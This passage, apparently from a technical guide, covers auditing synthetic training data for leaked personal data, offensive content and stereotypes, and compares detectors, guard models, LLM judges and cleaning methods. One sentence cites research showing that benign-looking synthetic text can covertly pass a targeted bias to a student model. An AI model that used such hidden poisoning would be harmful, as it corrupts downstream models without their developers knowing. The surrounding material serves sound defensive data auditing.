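The Finance share of phantoms may not carry over to other data. The Finance records and both Panorama sets are themselves synthetic, so their "users" were never real people. Synthetic bank records may contain more predictable details than real ones, which would make accidental matches more likely. Differential privacy cut the held-out matches in Finance from 271 to 11, which suggests that many phantoms arose because ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model what such records usually contain.

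### Copied wording and copied meaning

Checks for the other two classes of disclosure found problems that a PII detector would miss. Gemini was told not to copy sentences, but the rewritten Finance records still shared 26,602 word sequences with the training records and 1,676 with the held-out ones. The test also rejected the hypothesis of zero learning for Panorama and the tweets.

New York Times comments show why the test has to allow for repeated matches from one record. Of 1,368 matching sequences, 1,358 came from training records, but the test did not reject the hypothesis of zero learning. One copied passage of 20 words contains 55 sequences of 11 to 20 words, so a few copied comments could produce most of those matches.

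The paper's sequence counts for the fine-tuned models need checking before anyone relies on them. For Finance, it lists 11,942 training matches out of 20,491, or 58%, but gives a lower bound of 83% for the same share, so at least one figure must be wrong.

Matching by meaning was the most revealing method for rewritten text. In all six datasets, the synthetic records were closer to the training records than to the held-out ones. Amin and colleagues also tested whether closeness could reveal which records the generator had received. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen held-out one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC reached 0.93 for New York Times comments and 0.86 for tweets, the two datasets with no PII result. One synthetic record reworded a comment about football titles won with drug money but kept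 the same clubs and argument, so someone who knew the original would recognise it.

### An earlier audit with planted records

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Canary's Echo* that synthetic text can reveal which records were used to train the model that generated it. They used canaries, artificial records that an auditor plants in the training data to look for traces of them later. They made 1,000 canaries, added about half to a set of film reviews or news articles, usually repeating each one 12 or 16 times, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the result. Then they tried to identify the added canaries from the synthetic text alone.

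Their best method counted how often pairs of words occurred together in the synthetic text and used the counts to estimate how probable each canary was. It then compared that estimate with the results from four other models, each trained with a different selection of canaries. When the canaries resembled the ordinary records, the AUC reached 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news. Someone with access to the fine-tuned model could achieve an AUC above 0.9.

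Very little of this came from copying. Hardly any eight-word sequences from the canaries appeared in the synthetic film reviews, whether or not the model had trained on those canaries. The evidence came from slight changes in which words occurred together. Such limited copying is reassuring for someone worried about leaked phone numbers, but less so for someone whose presence in the records is itself sensitive, such as a patient of an addiction clinic.

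Strange canaries were also poor tests of synthetic text, because the model memorised them well but rarely produced anything like them when asked for an ordinary film review. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an odd ending worked better. Similarly, a real letter that is unusual but starts like all the others may be more exposed than one that is strange throughout.

The canary audit needs four extra rounds of fine-tuning and doesn't identify which real details have leaked. The held-out audit needs no canaries or extra models, and it produces a list of matches to inspect. In Amin and colleagues' comparison on fine-tuned models, the held-out method did better on Finance and Panorama. On Panorama+, the canary method detected a small but significant effect, while the matching methods detected none. A hospital with very sensitive records might reasonably run both audits.

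### When there are no source records to compare

The held-out audit suits datasets made from seeds, rewritten documents or private records, if the creator sets some records aside before generation starts. If the generator has already used every record, there is no control group, and the creator has to generate the data again from a random subset of the records.

A dataset made from bare instructions has no source records to check. If Ewan Starling's phone number came from the teacher's pre-training, the creator can only look for it on the web or in open collections of training text. Finding it shows that the number exists, and finding it next to the same name makes copying likely. Finding nothing proves little, because most developers don't publish their training data, pages disappear from the web, and many phone numbers in use have never been online.

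A dataset's creator can use a control group. For each of 1,000 flagged phone numbers, a program could make a second number by changing the last four digits, then search for both. If it finds 40 of the original numbers and only 10 of the altered ones, the teacher model is probably reproducing some real numbers. If the counts are about equal, most of the matches are probably coincidences. The test can't show where any particular number came from.

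### Why phantoms still matter

It makes little difference to the owner of a phone number whether a model copied it or made it up. Once the number is in a public dataset as the contact for a missing parcel or an escort service, people may call it, and models trained on the dataset may repeat it. Invented phone numbers often match real ones because so many of the possible numbers are in use. If a model invents 10,000 numbers in a format where 30% are assigned, about 3,000 will belong to someone.

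An invented name can cause a different problem by matching a real person's. Suppose the teacher writes a fictional news story in which a vet called Ewan Starling loses his licence for cruelty. If a real vet has that name, readers may think the story is about him. The problem gets worse the more the invented details happen to fit him, even though no record of him was used. The law on such coincidences may be unclear, but the story could damage his practice regardless. Amin and colleagues likewise warn that data that only appears to leak private information can still be a problem once it is in use.

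The phantom rate is therefore useful for finding out what the generator learned from its records, but it isn't a reason to leave phantoms in the dataset.

### Using identifiers that belong to nobody

The simplest protection is to use contact details that can't belong to anyone. Internet standards reserve example.com, example.org and example.net for use in examples. In North America, the numbers 555-0100 to 555-0199 are set aside for fiction in each area code, and the British regulator Ofcom reserves 07700 900000 to 07700 900999 for television and radio drama. The phone number and email address in Ewan Starling's message both come from these reserved sets.

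Telling the teacher to use such details helps, but a program should supply them and check that the output contains no others. Selvam and Ghosh gave OpenAI's o3-mini a complete profile for each fictional person, and it still sometimes made up social media usernames that weren't in the profile, any of which could belong to a real account. They corrected many of these with code and acknowledge that some may remain.

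No personal names are reserved for fictional people. Selvam and Ghosh took theirs from Faker, a program that generates plausible names and other details for different countries, and one of their fictional people is called Karen Smith. Many real people have that name. They are protected because everything else about her, from her job to her family, is invented, though a real Karen Smith could still match part of the profile. A rarer name would match fewer people, but a match would be more damaging because readers would be surer who was meant.

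PANORAMA also shows how real people can get into a dataset that is meant to be fictional. Articles written from the profiles alone were repetitive, so Selvam and Ghosh gave the model a real person's Wikipedia biography with each profile, as inspiration for the structure of the life story. They strictly forbade the model from using any facts from the biography, but a filter that compared names and similar details still rejected 326 of 10,000 articles as contaminated. The filter could have missed a real person's life story retold with the names changed.

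The dataset has 384,789 texts about 9,674 people, and Selvam and Ghosh published the full profiles, linked to the texts by an ID. Other creators could do the same by having a program generate all the names and contact details and keep a register of them. They could then check every detector flag against the register. A flagged phone number that is in the register came from the program, and it belongs to nobody if the program used only reserved numbers. The numbers to investigate are those missing from the register, because they came from the teacher or a source text.

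## Finding hateful and offensive text

Before running a detector for offensive text, a dataset's creator has to decide which categories count as offensive, what the dataset is for, and whether to judge the prompt, the response or both together.

Published definitions differ enough to change the result. *Guardians and Offenders* collects several. Google's Jigsaw defined toxic remarks in 2017 as rude or disrespectful ones that drive people out of a conversation, while Meta's 2022 definition of harassment covers attacks based on characteristics such as race, disability or serious illness. "You write like a drunk toddler" is offensive by Jigsaw's definition but not by Meta's. A list of categories borrowed from another paper can also be too broad. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OutSafe-Bench*, sort risky content into nine categories that include copyright and political sensitivity, so an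 overall "unsafe" rate based on that list would be a poor measure of abuse.

The dataset's purpose matters just as much. In the examples below, "geezer" is a mild stand-in for a slur.

| Response | In data for a polite assistant | In data for training a detector |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't write a joke that calls pensioners old geezers." | Acceptable, unless the policy bans the word itself | Useful, labelled as a harmless mention |
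| "Some nineteenth-century American job adverts said 'No Irish need apply'." | Acceptable | Useful, labelled as harmless history |
| "Typical geezer, can't even work a phone." | Offensive | Useful, labelled as an insult about age |

A single "contains offensive language" label would group insults with refusals that mention them. Separate labels for whether a row attacks someone, quotes an attack, or discusses one are better.

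The response alone can also mislead. "Yes, nearly all of them" looks harmless until one reads the question, "Are pensioners stupid?" An innocent response can also look harmful. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which reports work on the open Swiss language model Apertus, describes a prompt asking for an English translation of a Portuguese exchange in which one person threatens to "break" another, who laughs. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag the Portuguese prompt, but the English response raised the violence score by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the translation was faithful. Someone looking only at the scores would think that the model had introduced the threat. The creator should therefore judge the prompt by itself, and then the response with the prompt in view.

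### Word lists and toxicity scorers

The simplest tool is a word list. A program compares each word in a row with the list and outputs any matches. This is fast, and anyone can see why the program flagged a row. But a list containing "geezer" flags a refusal that repeats the word as well as an insult that uses it, and it misses "People that age shouldn't be allowed to vote".

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both false alarms and missed hate speech. Their harmless test sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult in order to object to it, while their hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. In English, a list of offensive words flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the hateful ones. When the researchers restored very common words that had been removed from the list,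 it flagged 70% and missed 46%. Many of the correct flags came from words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of the false alarms.

A toxicity scorer is a classifier trained on text that people have labelled. It gives each row a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the creator applies a threshold to that score. The best-known scorer is Jigsaw's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another tool.

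In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers' long dependence on Perspective. It relied on one company's definition of toxicity, and the company updated the model without version numbers, which made results hard to reproduce. A dataset creator choosing a replacement has good reason to prefer a classifier that anyone can download, and to record its exact version.

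### Safety classifiers and language-model judges

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a language model trained to apply a safety policy to conversations. Llama Guard 4 and Llama-Guard-2 both output a safety label and a harm category, according to *SalamahBench* (2026). PolyGuard, a multilingual alternative, also labels whether a response is a refusal, which helps dataset creators find refusals that repeat an insult.

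Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a label between "safe" and "unsafe", called "controversial". Whether a dataset's creator counts this label as a flag greatly affects how many harmless sentences are flagged. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard labelled 40% to 50% of Sabadin and colleagues' harmless sentences "unsafe" in ten of eleven languages. Counting "controversial" as a flag as well raised this to between 78% and 85%.

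A general language model can also classify text using a policy that the creator writes. One line of the policy might be "Flag text that demeans people because of their age, but not text that reports or rejects such a view." The creator can ask the model for a verdict, a category and the exact words that justify the flag. This method is the most flexible because the creator can choose the categories.

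The choice of model matters a great deal. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models the same instruction and about 1,400 English items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks.

| Judge | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |
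| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |

Llama flagged nearly everything, so its low miss rate is little evidence that it can tell harmful items from harmless ones. OLMo missed over half of the harmful items, including the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. Most of these models are small, and the largest current ones may well do better. Some of the benchmarks label prompts, some label prompt-response pairs, and one labels the morality of described actions, so a creator can't assume that a judge's overall score applies to hateful text in responses.

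Hu also tested four guard models on six of the benchmarks. All four had lower false-alarm rates than the general models' average of 33%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma missed many of these because its policy covers only four types of harm. A dataset creator should compare a guard's categories with their own list before choosing it.

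Small changes to the instruction can also change which errors a judge makes. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In four of them, the judge's main type of error switched between false alarms and misses. Running a sample with both letter assignments is an easy way to find this problem.

### Setting a threshold on labelled rows

To set a threshold, the creator needs rows from the dataset that people have labelled. A random sample will contain too few offensive rows, so the creator can add rows that several detectors flagged and some realistic ones written for the purpose.

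Suppose reviewers label 100 offensive rows and 900 acceptable ones, and the creator tries three thresholds on a toxicity scorer. The full dataset has 100,000 rows, of which an estimated 500 are offensive.

| Threshold | Offensive rows found in the sample | Acceptable rows flagged in the sample | Expected flags in the dataset | Offensive rows missed in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10,425 | 25 |
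| 0.5 | 85 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 3,410 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 1,295 | 200 |

If the reviewers have time to read 3,500 rows, 0.5 is the best of these thresholds. The creator should then test it on other labelled rows, since a threshold tends to look slightly better on the rows used to pick it.

A multilingual dataset needs a check in each language. The open toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless French sentences a typical score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese sentences a typical score of 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified most of the harmless Portuguese sentences as toxic.

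Comparing a detector's error rates across languages takes many labels. If the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and the creator tests 100 rows per language, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points on average through chance alone. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 rows per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 rows per language. These row counts apply separately to harmful and harmless rows.

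Language-model judges can also give a probability with each verdict, but it is usually too high. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts the probability to log-odds, divides by a number fitted on labelled items, and converts the result back. The best divisor was 2.7 for OLMo, which turns a stated 99% into 85%, and 9.0 for Llama, which turns 99% into about 62%. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it changed no verdicts. It also kept the items in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a creator choose which ones to send for human review.

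Ordering items by the model's confidence can be useful without any correction. Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8% when Hu set aside the half of the items on which it was least confident. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was often confident when it was wrong. Most creators can't have people read half of a large dataset, but they can use a labelled sample to test whether reading the 5% on which the model is least confident would help.

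### Dialects, minority groups and other languages

Some false alarms mainly affect particular groups of people. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels were part of the problem, because annotators rated the tweets as less offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Newer detectors may do better, but Hu's benchmark does not report results by dialect. If a dataset contains dialogues in a dialect, the creator should label a separate sample of them, because the filter may otherwise remove much of that dialect.

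Mentions of minority groups cause similar errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged one of Hu's harmless items, which describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. Sabadin and colleagues' smallest guard model flagged 52% of harmless sentences using reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use for themselves. It also flagged about 65% of sentences that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it. Refusals that name an insult closely resemble those sentences, so a detector may flag many of the teacher's best answers.

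The same study compared five tools in eleven languages. The table shows English and the two languages in which the guard models did worst. In each cell, the first number is the share of harmless sentences flagged and the second is the share of hateful sentences missed.

| Tool | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
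| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

In Arabic, the word list wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless sentences, but it found none of the hateful ones. Using a larger guard model helped much less in some languages than in others. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the chance that Qwen3Guard scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one rose from 65% for the small version to 81% for the large one. In Hindi it stayed at 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

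These tests are deliberately hard, and the guard models were designed to judge requests to a chatbot, so error rates on ordinary synthetic text should be lower. But people labelling the same sentences usually did much better. In 51 of the 55 combinations of tool and language, the tool was reliably worse than individual native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

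Detectors can miss unsafe text that relies on local usage, even in a widely spoken language. *TWGuard* (2026) reports that on text in Taiwanese Mandarin, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 2.6% of safe items but missed 43.6% of unsafe ones. The misses included local slang and hostile remarks phrased as casual questions.

### Two filters in use

The Apertus team trained toxicity classifiers for pre-training text in English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The main source of labels was a public collection of texts scored for five categories of toxicity, which are bias based on race or origin, bias based on gender or sexuality, religious bias, bias based on ability, and violence and abuse. The team counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero in any of the five. For Chinese, the team added a set of comments labelled for toxicity about sexuality.

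Toxic examples were scarce, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues discarded harmless ones until each language had equal numbers of both. They held back 10% of the examples for validation. A multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, converted each document to a list of numbers, and a small network for each language used the list to compute a toxicity score. The team then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

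This method takes little enough compute to run on web-scale data, and the team published the classifiers. But Apertus trained on text in 1,811 languages, so most of them had no toxicity classifier. For the languages that had one, the 5% cut-off removes the same share of text however much of it is toxic. If 0.1% of a million documents were toxic, the filter would remove at least 49,000 harmless ones. If 10% were toxic, at least 50,000 toxic documents would remain. For a synthetic dataset, where open abuse is probably rare, it makes more sense to use the ranking to decide which rows people read first.

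*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) examines how models represent sentences. For the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 38,250 sentences in groups that shared a meaning, a grammatical form or some other property, as well as 750 pairs of paraphrases. The prompts forbade offensive, sexual and political content, brand names and PII. DeepSeek-V4-Pro audited the sentences under the same restrictions, and the pipeline dropped or rewrote those that failed.

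The researchers handled text from public datasets separately. They removed whatever Llama Guard 4 labelled unsafe and used named-entity recognition to flag mentions of people for review.

Forbidding such content before generation is sensible, especially for simple sentences that don't need it. The audit's contribution is harder to judge. The logs record at least 29,780 discarded sentences in the grouped set, but the reasons included wrong length, bad grammar and repeated wording, and the published counts do not list offensive content separately. The researchers checked ten random examples of each of the five types by hand, and all met the requirements of their type. That sample is too small to rule out rare offensive sentences, and Wu and Khosla acknowledge that some may remain.

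The audit also used a model from the same family as the generator, while Llama Guard 4 seems to have screened only the public text. Running it on the generated sentences too would have added a judge from another developer with little extra effort.

### What a refusal-trained teacher is likeliest to leave in

In Magpie, only one row per 100,000 was flagged for hate, which suggests that open abuse is rare when nobody asks for it. Stereotypes are much more common because they can appear in friendly, well-written text that doesn't trigger a refusal from the teacher model. "She was remarkably well spoken for a cleaner" is meant as praise but implies that cleaners usually speak badly, and most detectors would probably not flag it.

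In *StereoTales*, the largest recent measurement, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Other models then recorded which further traits the writing model had given the character.

The researchers looked for traits that appeared unusually often together, measured by a ratio called lift:

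lift = share of characters with trait B among those with trait A / share of characters with trait B overall

Lift measures how common an attribute is in one group relative to all characters. If 10% of all characters work in finance but 30% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically significant pairs of attributes with a lift of at least 2, then asked 247 people in Britain whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. They counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

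Every model produced harmful associations, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with financial jobs. More capable models did no better, and many associations appeared only in certain languages. The raters were British and may have misjudged some associations that depend on another culture, so the counts for languages other than English are less certain.

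A detector that checks one row at a time can't find a stereotype that appears across many stories, because each story about a Jewish banker may be inoffensive on its own. A dataset's creator can instead record the characters' traits in a sample of stories and calculate the lift for each pair of traits. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

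Personas have similar problems. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that five models favoured young, educated, white, heterosexual Westerners when asked to invent people from answers to personality questionnaires. When the answers indicated extreme psychoticism, a trait linked to hostility and impulsiveness, several models produced too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), the stereotypes were often complimentary. Models had Black personas describe themselves as resilient and strong, and personas who weren't white often talked about their heritage and culture.

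*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) examined more than 100,000 debates that four models generated in seven languages. The models gave Arabs the negative role in at least 89% of debates about terrorism and religion, and Africans in up to 77% of those about "backwardness". These figures greatly overstate what an ordinary prompt would produce, because the instructions required the model to choose one group as "modern" and another as "stereotyped". They are still good evidence of which group a model picks when a task needs a negative role, as many requests for stories and debates do.

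Text without a visible stereotype may not be neutral. In August 2026, Cho, Kim and colleagues reported in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that benign-looking synthetic text can pass a targeted bias to a student model.

### Letting the teacher judge its own text

Having the teacher or a sibling model check the finished rows is convenient, but models may favour their own work. Comparing scores alone can't establish this, because a model's own answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with separate reference judgments of quality.

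*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human labels and six unrelated judges for the same purpose. Suppose people prefer a Llama model's answer in 50% of comparisons, the unrelated judges prefer it in 52%, and a Llama judge prefers it in 58%. The Llama judge's self-preference is then six percentage points. Most pairs of a judge and a related generator in the study showed some self-preference. Detailed scoring criteria may not remove it, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it persisted when judges used them.

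The effect is not universal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families for it and found no significant preference in any. All of this research also concerns the quality of answers, so it doesn't directly show that a teacher overlooks its own offensive text.

Shared blind spots are probably the bigger problem, and were already a concern when Llama-Guard-2 checked Magpie. Le Jeune and colleagues tested for them by having the story-writing models rate the same associations as the human participants. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation), so the models detected much of the harm. But compared with people, they underrated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and overrated those about gender.

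Models from different companies shared these errors, so a second judge can make the same ones as the first. A judge from another family is still worth using because it removes the risk of self-preference and may catch mistakes particular to the teacher's family. But if both models label a story about a poor immigrant harmless, their agreement is only weak evidence that it is.

Yan and colleagues used a jury of five models from four companies, weighting each model's score by its accuracy on a safety benchmark. Averaging reduces the influence of one inaccurate model, but it can hide a high score from the only model that detected a problem. If one model scores a row 9 out of 10 for prejudice and four equally weighted models score it 0, the average is 1.8. Sending such disagreements to a person is safer when the goal is to find rare offensive rows.

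People should also read a random sample of the rows that every judge passed, plus extra rows about the groups whose stereotypes models underrate. The reviewers should be native speakers, and at least two should label each row independently, since the French annotators' results show how far people's labels can differ from the intended ones. If the reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of sentence, the written policy probably needs another example.

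## Deleting, masking, rewriting or keeping what is flagged

When a reviewer confirms that a row contains personal data or offensive content, the dataset's creator can delete the row, mask the flagged words, rewrite the row or keep it unchanged. Suppose the creator used a real vet's message as the seed for the email about Ewan Starling's missing parcel.

| Action | What the row becomes | What it loses | What it can leave behind |
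|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | The complaint, and one example of how people write such emails | Other rows written from the same seed |
| Mask | "Hello, it's NAME, one of the vets in Ostrelby. Order NUMBER hasn't arrived. I can't drive to the depot until my new hip heals." | Natural wording | The job, the town and the operation |
| Rewrite | "Hello, it's Nell Harrow from the bakery. My order hasn't arrived. I can't drive to the depot until my car is mended." | The true facts | Details that the rewriter missed, and new ones that happen to fit somebody |
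| Keep | The original email | Nothing | Everything |

Keeping this email would be hard to justify, since a dataset of customer messages doesn't need to identify Ewan Starling. But the creator would keep an insult in a dataset for training detectors.

### Deletion

Deleting a row is the surest way to remove its content, and synthetic rows are often easy to replace. In *SCALEFeedback* (2025), a model wrote fictional computer science assignments that imitated real students' work. A second model checked each one for the real names, ID numbers and email addresses in the source. If any appeared, the pipeline discarded the assignment and generated another. This check requires source data, which a dataset generated from instructions alone doesn't have.

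The main drawback of deleting flagged text is that false alarms are deleted too. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 Italian letters, of which 1,000 contain personal data. A detector that finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will flag 900 letters that contain personal data and 3,800 that don't. Deleting all 4,700 would remove almost a quarter of the Italian letters.

### Masking

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily someone could identify people from a text after an anonymisation tool had processed it. The researchers took combinations of traits, such as date of birth and race, from US census data and added made-up names and addresses. A language model wrote texts that mentioned these details. The researchers ran 12 tools on the texts, then had another model try to recover them. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier,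 such as an address, or if the recovered traits fitted fewer than five people in the United States.

The re-identification risk was 44% when the texts gave the details in standard form and 69% when they gave them in unusual ways. When a text only implied a detail, most tools failed to reduce the risk. The researchers deliberately chose people with identifying combinations of traits, so the risk in an ordinary dataset should be lower. The results still show that masking often leaves enough information to identify someone.

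Tools based on language models removed identifying details more precisely than those based on named-entity recognition, though they needed more computation. One of them repeatedly edited a text in response to another model's guesses about the person. It greatly reduced the risk when given an exact list of the traits to hide, but did worse with a generic list. A creator who uses such a tool should therefore base the list on what reviewers found in the dataset.

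Masking also may not change a dataset's legal status. Krčo and colleagues explain that data without direct identifiers is pseudonymous under the GDPR, which still applies to it. A British standard counts health data as anonymous only if at least five people could match each record.

### Generative Data Refinement

The main evidence that rewriting can do better comes from Generative Data Refinement, a Google DeepMind method that Jiang and colleagues tested on personal identifiers, private facts, computer code and abusive forum posts.

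For the first test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote more than 20,000 sentences, and a program inserted correctly formatted identifiers from 108 categories, such as Canadian driving licence numbers. Gemini then had to replace each identifier with an obvious fake of the same length, using one instruction for all categories. Its recall was 99% and its precision 80%, compared with 53% and 52% for a commercial detector. The test may have favoured Gemini, since it had also written the sentences.

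Precision was measured only on numeric identifiers, whose digits also appeared in harmless sentences. With equal numbers of identifiers and harmless sentences, these results imply the rewriter changed about a quarter of the harmless numbers. Those numbers were deliberately confusing, so the rate should be lower in ordinary text. But most datasets contain far more harmless numbers than ID numbers, so it is safer to send the rewriter only rows that a detector has flagged.

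Smaller models had similar recall but much lower precision. Adding examples to the instruction helped, as long as half of them showed harmless numbers that should be left alone. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, the small Gemini Flash 8B outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro on both measures, so a dataset creator may not need a large model for this.

The second test measured what a student model learns from the cleaned data. Jiang and colleagues generated descriptions of 10,000 fictional companies, treating the current chief executive's name as public and the incoming one's as private. They then trained small Gemini models on questions and answers about the companies, using three versions of the data.

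| Training data | Correct answers about public facts | Correct answers about private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted with the commercial detector | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

Redaction destroyed the public facts because the detector removed people's names even when they weren't private. Rewriting kept most of these facts, but under favourable conditions, because the instruction specified exactly which fact was private. That is much harder to specify for a mixed collection of letters.

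The rewriter also replaced each private name with another one. For one company, "Samuel Chen" became "Isabella Rodriguez", so the student would learn a false answer. This does no harm if the company is fictional, but if it is real, the row could become false personal data about a real Isabella Rodriguez.

### Rewriting code and abuse

The code test used 1.2 million lines from 479 open-source projects, in which experts had marked the lines containing PII. The commercial detector and the rewriter both recognised most of the projects that contained PII, but the detector also flagged many clean projects and often failed to find the marked lines. The rewriter agreed well with the experts on which lines contained PII and which did not.

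Many of the rewriter's false alarms were harmless, such as replacing one placeholder with another. Others damaged the code. In one line that hashed a user's password, the rewriter replaced the variable name with "abcdef", so the program would no longer work. Jiang and colleagues found such errors relatively rare and note that automatic code checks can catch many of them. The rewriter also missed some strings that the experts had marked, including hash values. In a few cases the experts themselves had missed something, such as a storage address with a company's name in it.

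For the test on abuse, the researchers took 100,000 pairs of messages from a 4chan board notorious for racism and sexism. Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote them in neutral language while trying to preserve any facts. The average toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini invented. A creator should check the highest scores as well as the average.

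The rewritten messages were almost as varied as the originals. Pairs of rewritten messages shared about a third as many two-word phrases as pairs of invented conversations. A student model trained on the rewritten set also answered 92% of 5,000 quiz questions based on facts in the original posts, more than before training. These are good reasons to rewrite real text when variety matters.

But some of the published examples show that neutral wording can distort what people wrote. One user accused another of wanting the country to be "swarmed by foreigners". In the rewritten version, the other user is "concerned about immigration", which is nearly the opposite. Another message falsely claimed that none of England's left-leaning voters supported Brexit. The rewrite kept the claim but removed insults that might have made a reader more sceptical of it. A toxicity score would not reveal either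 problem, so someone has to compare a sample of rewritten rows with the originals.

Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, at worst, it takes about a third as much as training a model once on the same data. The creator only has to rewrite the data once, and using a small rewriter or rewriting only the flagged rows takes much less computation.

### When the rewriter refuses or misses something

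The model that rewrites flagged rows is usually refusal-trained too, so it may refuse to process a row full of slurs. A program that doesn't check for refusals would then save "I can't help with that" as the cleaned text. The creator should search the output for refusals, try another model on those rows, and delete any that still can't be rewritten.

Safety training doesn't always prevent a model from rewriting toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, to rewrite text that began with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The paper reports that rewriting neutralised even highly toxic text. In its results for 20,000 prompts, only 0.01% of the rewritten texts counted as toxic, though the highest toxicity score was 52%.

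Personal data seems harder to remove completely. In the held-out audit by Amin and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash left 116 rare identifiers in rewritten job postings despite instructions to leave out PII. Recall was 99% in the earlier test, but the sentences there usually made it obvious that the inserted string was an identifier, which real documents often don't. After rewriting, a creator should search each new row for the strings flagged in the original, then run the detectors again in case the rewriter has added something.

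### How much a student inherits from its teacher

Some bad rows will probably survive any cleaning, so it matters how much a model trained on the data learns from them. The closest evidence comes from research on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In soft distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In hard distillation, it trains on text the teacher wrote, as it would with a synthetic dataset.

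In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model with 12 billion parameters on a million passages of web text. They then used the same passages to train two models with 1.4 billion parameters, a student by soft distillation from the teacher and a comparison model directly on the text. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the comparison model 0.17% and the student 0.07%.

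The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the comparison model had not. The student memorised only 18 of these, or 0.9%, although the paper's introduction gives 2%.

For hard distillation, the researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and trained a new student on the teacher's output. This student's overall memorisation rate was also 0.07%, but it memorised 50 of the 1,955 passages, about 2.7 times as many as the first student.

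Those figures leave out passages that the comparison model had also memorised, which matter to a dataset creator too. The teacher's text contained copies of 3,327 passages in all. The student trained on this text could reproduce 723 of them, or about 22%. Most were repetitive passages that models of this kind memorise easily.

An ordinary synthetic dataset should contain far fewer copies, because its prompts don't usually include the opening of a document from the teacher's training data. Seeds and rewritten documents are exceptions. The test also required an exact match of 50 tokens, so it provides little evidence about whether a student would learn a single phone number.

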